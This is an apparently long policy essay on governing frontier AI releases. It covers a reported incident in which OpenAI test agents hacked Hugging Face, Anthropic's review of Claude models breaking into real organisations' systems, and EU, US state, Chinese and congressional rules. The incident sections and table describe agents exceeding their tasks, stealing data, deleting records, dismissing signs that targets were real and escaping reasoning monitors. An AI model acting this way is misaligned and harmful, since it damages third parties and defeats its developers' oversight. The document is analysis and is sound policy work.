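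Outside experts disagreed about whether the system had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says it had not, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly outside what OpenAI wanted. He also thinks OpenAI was lucky that the victim was another AI company and not ordinary people. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, notes that developers have run tests like this for years. The models are now strong enough for a failed test to spill over into real systems.

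### Fewer safeguards inside than outside

OpenAI protected the models it sold better than the model it was testing. It had switched off many safeguards for the test, as is normal, and was relying on the closed environment to prevent harm. It later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight.

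A rule that covered only release would never have applied to the main model. OpenAI has since locked away the model's weights and paused part of the training of its newest models. Staff now have 30 minutes after a severe alert to show that it is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. In August the company found a fourth, from January. The instructions in each test told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

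| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
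| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first batch, and neither had noticed anything. The January incident had gone undiscovered for about seven months.

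In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had changed its mind. When its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued its attack until the evidence was unmistakable. The research model had originally stopped, but this looks like luck, since it carried on in most re-runs. Anthropic concluded that its models had dismissed evidence that got in the way of the task, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this serious.

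Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably right, and anyone running such tests should start there. But OpenAI had checked its closed environment, and the agents still found unknown flaws in it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone won't prevent a repeat. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they also judged it to be a simulation.

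The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

### The models that stay inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

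Nobody outside the companies can check these accounts, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the accounts are consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had already published about their own incidents. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

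Anthropic's reply also exposes a weakness in the internal-only idea. If a company can't control a model, using it for internal research is risky, because internal models have access to the company's code and may help design their successors. Thieves may also steal them. Keeping a model internal reduces misuse by customers, which was the reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but it does much less to stop a model from misbehaving on its own.

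*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Amos Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The SAFE AI Act, a bill pending in Congress, would cover internal use. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

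Two of the five principles that Amodei proposed in November for legislation also apply well before release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and "speed limits" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for capabilities research is a voluntary step in that direction.

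The two-week wait would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. That attack came out of training and testing, which have to happen before anyone can say whether a model is fit for research work. The break-in also came 60 days after the first message between agents. The wait could still be useful if the testers look for such behaviour and have the authority to extend it when they find any.

### Who goes without

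Defenders are the most directly harmed when a developer withholds a model that is good at finding flaws. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, drew this lesson from the attack on his company and calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A programme such as Project Glasswing can give some defenders access without a general release, but a hospital or a small software company is unlikely to be selected.

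Holding back a capability also puts researchers outside the company at a disadvantage. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, using an unreleased version of Claude that mathematicians elsewhere did not have. Safety researchers also depend on companies for access. METR's team could examine the Hugging Face agents only because OpenAI invited them in, shared more than a thousand transcripts and gave them free computing that METR valued at about $400,000. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* observed that, for the first time with modern language models, safety features were changing who could use frontier AI.

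When the United States holds back a capability, foreigners may not get access even if their governments are friendly. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, published in July, criticises the US government for putting Americans' access ahead of everyone else's when it restricted Fable. It advises other countries to make sure their businesses can switch to non-American models running in non-American data centres. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration's unpublished framework leaves it unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would also hurt the United States, because it would cut off the UK AI Security Institute, one of the few bodies with long experience of attacking frontier models' safeguards.

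### Power for the few who have access

The Economist also warns that if regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, the few people with access would gain great power. The policy writer Anton Leicht describes in *Locked Down* how this could happen without anyone planning it.

In his account, developers start by consulting officials voluntarily, partly because they fear what the government will do if they don't. Once an intelligence agency sees every model first, it can delay a release by taking longer over its tests. Each new scare brings another restriction, which officials soften after protests but rarely remove. Eventually a government could use the best AI to monitor chips and rival developers, and so stop others from catching up as they normally do with a new technology.

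The early part of this story matches what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. The later part is speculation, and Chinese developers have so far kept catching up within months. But a government could abuse even a temporary lead, and secrecy would make the abuse hard to see.

Leicht would accept a good deal more misuse if it let more of the world share in the benefits, but he does not conclude that developers should release everything. He also thinks it would be dishonest to argue for broad release on the grounds that the worst incidents so far have come from careful organisations, since those organisations had the strongest models first. He expects governments to tighten control whatever anyone writes, so he looks for ways to spread that control, such as keeping civilian agencies involved, protecting whistleblowers and building up independent testers.

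Sam Altman has defended a more permissive approach. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and their own agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to an executive who keeps a useful model from everyone else.

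### Small steps or one large jump

The Economist argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. People discover what a slightly better model can do, criminals try it out, and companies and officials adjust before the next one arrives. If a regulator holds back several generations and then releases the latest, everyone has to adjust to several generations of improvement at once.

Suppose a developer finishes a clearly stronger model every three months. If it withholds each one for a month, the public gets the improvements one at a time. If it withholds everything for a year, the public gets four improvements at once and has had no practice with the first three.

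The developer may not control when the jump comes. Open-weight models have been about four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so after a year's delay the public would probably already have the capability through a rival's model with weaker safeguards. A long delay by one company can therefore lead to the sudden jump without the intended protection.

This is a good argument against long restrictions on hosted models, but it is weaker where the first failure could be a pandemic. Gradual improvement also doesn't require publishing weights, since the public can get used to a hosted model.

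### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most effort into preparing society. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because people and organisations change slowly. They favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

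They object to nonproliferation partly because enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive as the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. They also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. If a country's defences depend on no attacker having a certain model, a single leak defeats them, and a flaw in one model can affect everyone when they all use the same few companies' models.

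They add that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A persuasive email might be for marketing or for fraud, and the model receives only the request. An email provider that sees the same message going to thousands of strangers is in a better position to stop it. They would therefore strengthen the defences around possible targets, along with incident reporting, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government.

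Events in 2026 support the practical objection. Within seven months of the Mythos announcement, two Chinese companies published weights for models nearly as capable as Mythos. The expectation that change will be slow is less comforting, because attackers may adopt new tools faster than defenders.

Members of the AI Futures Project replied to the essay in 2025, arguing that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies and may soon automate AI research itself. Later that year, some of them wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor about their common ground. The two sides still expected very different things from the coming decade, but they agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to speed up AI research drastically in secret, and that governments should watch for this. So even on the resilience view, there is a case for monitoring what companies do with unreleased models.

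Leicht concedes that open release might work against hacking, but he doesn't expect frightened officials to accept it. Lifland, writing in December 2026, objects to the idea itself. He thinks making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. If he is right, better defences at banks and hospitals won't be enough, because the danger comes from systems that nobody yet knows how to align.

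Resilience and restriction also depend on each other. Defenders need time to prepare, and a short restriction can provide it. In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner called the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and urged governments to use it to prepare instead of trying to make it last forever.

### When a restriction should end

How long a developer should hold a model back depends mainly on why. If the developer is worried about misuse by customers, the restriction should be short, because other developers will probably offer something similar within months, and defenders should use that time to prepare. If the developer is worried that the model will act against its wishes, withholding the model from customers doesn't solve the main problem. The developer also has to limit how it runs the model internally until it has good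 evidence that the model is under control.

A fixed deadline suits the first worry better than the second. An export order or a staged release could lapse after, say, 60 days unless the authority published evidence for renewing it. But a restriction on a model that has attacked other companies shouldn't lapse just because an official missed the deadline.

Earlier control could also concentrate power. An agency that can inspect models during training will know about new capabilities before anyone else, and if it keeps what it learns secret, it will have the sort of advantage that Leicht describes. Letting independent evaluators inspect the models too, and publishing their findings without the dangerous details, would reduce that advantage but not remove it, because someone would still have to decide which details are dangerous.

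Some measures serve both sides. A company can run internal models with the same safeguards it gives customers, and switch them off only for tests in a properly isolated environment. It can also report serious incidents quickly, which would help defenders without giving anyone access to a dangerous model. Hugging Face, for example, had to investigate an unknown attacker for days while OpenAI's logs contained the explanation. Announcing that a new capability exists would also help defenders, but rivals would learn what is possible.

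The hardest case is a model that defenders badly want and that its developer can't fully control. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack may have been one, since it found several previously unknown flaws. A developer could keep such a model isolated, have it search important software, and report the flaws it finds without letting outsiders use it. Defenders would get much of the benefit, but the developer would choose whose software to search first.

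## What do the laws and the pending bills require?

A government can impose four duties on the developer of a frontier model. A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish information or give it to officials. A duty to test requires it to measure the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. A duty to obtain approval, or licensing, forbids release until an authority agrees. A duty to withdraw lets the developer release the model without prior approval, but requires it to take the model off the market if an authority later orders it to.

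The differences matter because a law that requires only testing and disclosure would let a developer release a model it had found dangerous, as long as it published the finding. Conversely, the US government ordered Claude Fable off the market in June 2026, although no federal law had required anyone to test it.

| Existing law | Disclose | Test | Obtain approval | Withdraw on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
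| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly to officials | Yes, for the most capable models | No | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Only as the developer's own framework provides | No | No |
| China's rules for generative AI services | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, mainly for banned content | In practice, for services open to the public | Yes |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release the model.

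A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model, normally before the model goes on the market. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

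For the first year, the Commission could do almost nothing to enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

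The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations.

The companies have a possible defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the failed tests outside the law's scope, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the failed tests did affect Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

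The Commission's case looks stronger for models that were already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, and a version of it took part. The exemption may well cover the research model that did most of the damage, since OpenAI never meant to release it. Timing is also a difficulty for the Commission, because the duties were in force in July but its power to impose fines began only in August.

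### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

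SB 53 also covers models that are never released to the public. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can easily keep a commitment only to "consider" a pause, and SaferAI found such wording in many frameworks. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

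The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves a gap. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so that attack would probably count only if officials concluded that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. How broadly to read the definition is one of the more important choices California has to make in carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance around the world.

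New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar in its final form. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed with SB 315. None of the three state laws lets officials stop a release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

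Legislators in two of these states tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred some risky releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the amendments removed that ban.

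CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, describes a modest consensus that had formed by then around publishing safety frameworks. Disclosure was the requirement legislators could agree on before models began breaking into other companies' systems.

### China

China comes closest to requiring approval, but for a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. In practice, they wait for officials to accept the filing before launching the service.

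A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The company builds a bank of test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws at least 1,000 questions from it. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of these, and must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of ones it should refuse. Most of the risks concern political content, discrimination, and commercial or personal rights, so a model able to break into a hospital's network could still get a perfect score.

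The rules also apply to services, and they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. They did not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing model weights that anyone in the world can download.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, November 2026). It is unclear from the announcement whether a new law would require tests for hacking or weapons capabilities.

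Some Chinese experts do want such tests. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and many foreign institutions. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy risky systems or for reporting incidents. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position, but it shows that such testing has support among the companies and universities that a Chinese law would affect.

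### Earlier attempts in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the June 2026 executive order made its review voluntary. Members of Congress have been proposing binding rules for several years. In December 2024, five senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for sensitive fields such as biology and hacking.

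Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter bill in September 2025. It would have kept an advanced AI system off the market until it met safety criteria set through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have had 90 days to set up the programme. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) notes that the minimum penalty for breaking the rules would have been $1 million a day, the same figure California uses as its maximum. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

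In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan began with a broader and milder text, the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June 2026. Its safety rules resembled California's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold and would have fined developers up to $1 million a day.

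Unlike the state laws, the draft included a way to stop a release through the courts. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government authorises to test models against set standards, would have monitored the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a judge to block the release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the plan.

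Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this fast for Congress on any subject. On the same day, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a much narrower bill, which would create only a duty to withdraw. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

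The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then raised expectations of Congress. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But by mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

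### The three bills of late 2026

Three more ambitious bills were pending by early December. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
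| Stage | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft | New version of the July bill |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Standard for release | The regulator must approve | The model must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

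Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. The effect of licensing is clearest when the regulator is slow or undecided, because the developer has to wait for approval. A government that only has the power to block a model must act, and give its reasons, before the model is released. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for placing truly independent monitors inside every AI company.

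The SAFE AI Act would do the most before release. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and before outsiders got access. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing and other inputs go into them, and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would have been more relevant to the events of July than any rule about sales, because officials working inside OpenAI might have understood the early warning signs that its managers missed, though they might have missed them too.

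The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed damages from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI was careless, depending on the final wording. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They were still asking experts for comments on the text.

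The FRONTIER Act leaves the most up to developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the July version, which would have required every frontier developer to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new or substantially modified model by the time it was deployed. Large developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan's revision adds a power to block dangerous models, but without binding standards, developers will find it hard to know beforehand what might get a model blocked, as Anthropic did with the Fable letter.

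The effectiveness of any testing requirement also depends on the people who carry it out. Another plan would require testing before release but give nobody the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this requirement would have force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity" to keep up with every release.

### Which developers the rules reach

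Most of these laws and bills determine which models they cover by training computation, the developer's revenue or both. Those figures are easy to check, but computation only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, since distillation and better harnesses can add dangerous abilities with little extra computation.

Revenue is an even weaker guide to risk. Revenue thresholds spare small companies requirements they may be unable to afford, which is a fair aim, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model any safer. The July FRONTIER Act had three tiers, and only "very large" developers would have needed an independent verifier. A start-up that published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos would have had to write a report about it, but thousands of people could have downloaded the weights before any official read the report.

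The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, including foreign developers, and American law can reach foreign companies that do business in the United States. The Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro from Europe, and reputable websites would probably remove it, but people who already had the file would keep it, which only a duty that applies before release can prevent.

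### Timing

A serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most measures would begin in September 2028. In November 2026, METR reported that AI time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 32-fold in 18 months. Open-weight developers have been catching up with frontier hacking capabilities in well under a year.

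Some delay is reasonable because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards that don't yet exist. But it could require developers to report incidents and internal use much sooner, since large developers in California already do both.

The bills also face an earlier deadline, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Schiff introduced his a month before that date. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold the majority, so the December texts are best read as starting points for negotiation. President Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

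### Federal law and the states

The most bitter argument over the June draft was about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because similar duties would apply nationally and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

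Supporters wanted one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the July bill, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork." A company could reasonably worry about having to give each state a different report on the same model, but this concern is less pressing while the three existing laws are so alike.

Opponents feared being left with a weak federal law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption made it do more harm than good. His view seems right for a law that mostly requires disclosure. States passed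 the first American rules on frontier models while Congress was still debating, and a three-year ban would have stopped them from responding to the incidents of July.

None of the three late-2026 bills overrides stronger state laws. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says hers leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. But in September three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and let companies challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests. Because Thune leads the Senate's Republicans, a compromise may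 need to override state laws to some extent to pass.

### Free speech and published weights

A US law that required permission to publish model weights would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official approval before publication. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them looks like prior restraint.

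The main precedent comes from the fight over encryption exports. In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper explaining it. Officials said he did, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech, and then struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint.

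In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one, relying heavily on flaws in the licensing procedure. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, some applications had no firm deadline, and applicants could not get meaningful review in court. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

Opponents of licensing can argue that weights deserve the same protection. Researchers publish them so that others can study and build on their work, much as Bernstein wanted to. Weights are also information, as Shevlane pointed out, and a rule against sharing information because of what others might learn from it is close to censorship.

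The reply is that source code counts as speech because people use it to explain ideas to one another, while nobody can learn how to do anything by reading the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Weights are more like a compiled program, which only a machine can use. Even if weights are partly speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

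*Bernstein* is also a weaker precedent than people often suggest. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The opinion therefore binds no court. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but added that how far the government may regulate code depends partly on its practical function.

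The reply seems to be the stronger argument for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but a court would probably look closely at the procedure. A licensing law would be much safer in court if it had published criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. The order against Fable had none of these, though it concerned a hosted service, and regulating a hosted service is easier to defend than regulating publication. Under the June draft, an attorney general would have to persuade a court to block a model, so a judge would decide from the start. This would be slower, and a developer could upload the weights while the lawyers were still preparing.

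Judges have sometimes allowed a prior restraint when the feared harm was extreme. In 1979, a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published much the same information.

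## Who should set and enforce release standards?

Controlling a release involves four jobs: choosing how much risk to accept, writing the standard, testing the model, and blocking the release if the model fails. One organisation could do all four, but each job needs different strengths.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that different parties now hold the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure connecting them. Companies build models and decide on releases. Outside evaluators can examine a model and warn people about it, but they can't stop it.

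### Four jobs

Choosing how much risk to accept is a political decision. A test may indicate how much a model would help someone start an epidemic, but not whether faster medical research is worth that danger. Some regulators express such choices in numbers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the highest yearly risk of death that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public at 1 in 10,000, and treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An elected legislature is best suited to set such limits for AI, because the people who bear the risk can vote its members out. It can also take its time, since the limits should last for years.

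Writing the standard means turning that limit into requirements a tester can check, such as how long a model's safeguards must withstand skilled attackers. The writers need deep technical knowledge and have to revise the standard every few months. Developers have much of that knowledge, so they should contribute, but a public body should make the final decision, because a company could otherwise set the danger level just above what its next model can do.

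Testers need expertise and independence above all. Several organisations can test the same model, and they will probably find more problems because each will try different attacks. Blocking a release requires legal authority. A private body can refuse to certify a model, but that stops the release only if the law or customers require a certificate.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal authority | Reach across borders |
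|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest | Lowest | Fast | Over their own models | Their own hosted models, anywhere |
| Government agency | Limited by pay | Good from companies, weaker from politicians | Depends on staff | Can be full | Companies that do business in the country |
| Licensed verifiers | Good, but few exist | Depends on who picks and pays them | Fast if there are enough of them | Only what the law gives them | Can work in several countries |
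| Industry body | High | Low without supervision | Fast to start, slower to agree on rules | Over members, if they must join | Foreign members could join |
| International body | Borrowed from its members | Depends on its members | Slow | Very little at present | Widest |

### Developers

Developers have the best claim to expertise and speed, since they see a new capability first and can shut off a hosted model within minutes. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, agrees but warns of "authority without consequence", because a developer doesn't bear the full results of what its model does in someone else's business. He would let the hospital or bank using a model decide whether a particular action goes ahead, though he accepts that the most dangerous capabilities justify strong controls further up. Wang is promoting his own system for recording users' decisions.

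The main weakness of developers is that they judge their own products and employ the insiders who might object. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

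The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, including ones that would help rivals or thieves, but under either account, the company being evaluated decided what its staff were allowed to tell the evaluator. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to officials or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator. A law that relies on outside testers should protect the employees who answer their questions.

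Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that whoever challenges a release should do so before the decision, and that their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the outcome. They compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished. A company could adopt this rule immediately, but it would still decide for itself whether to follow it.

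### A government agency

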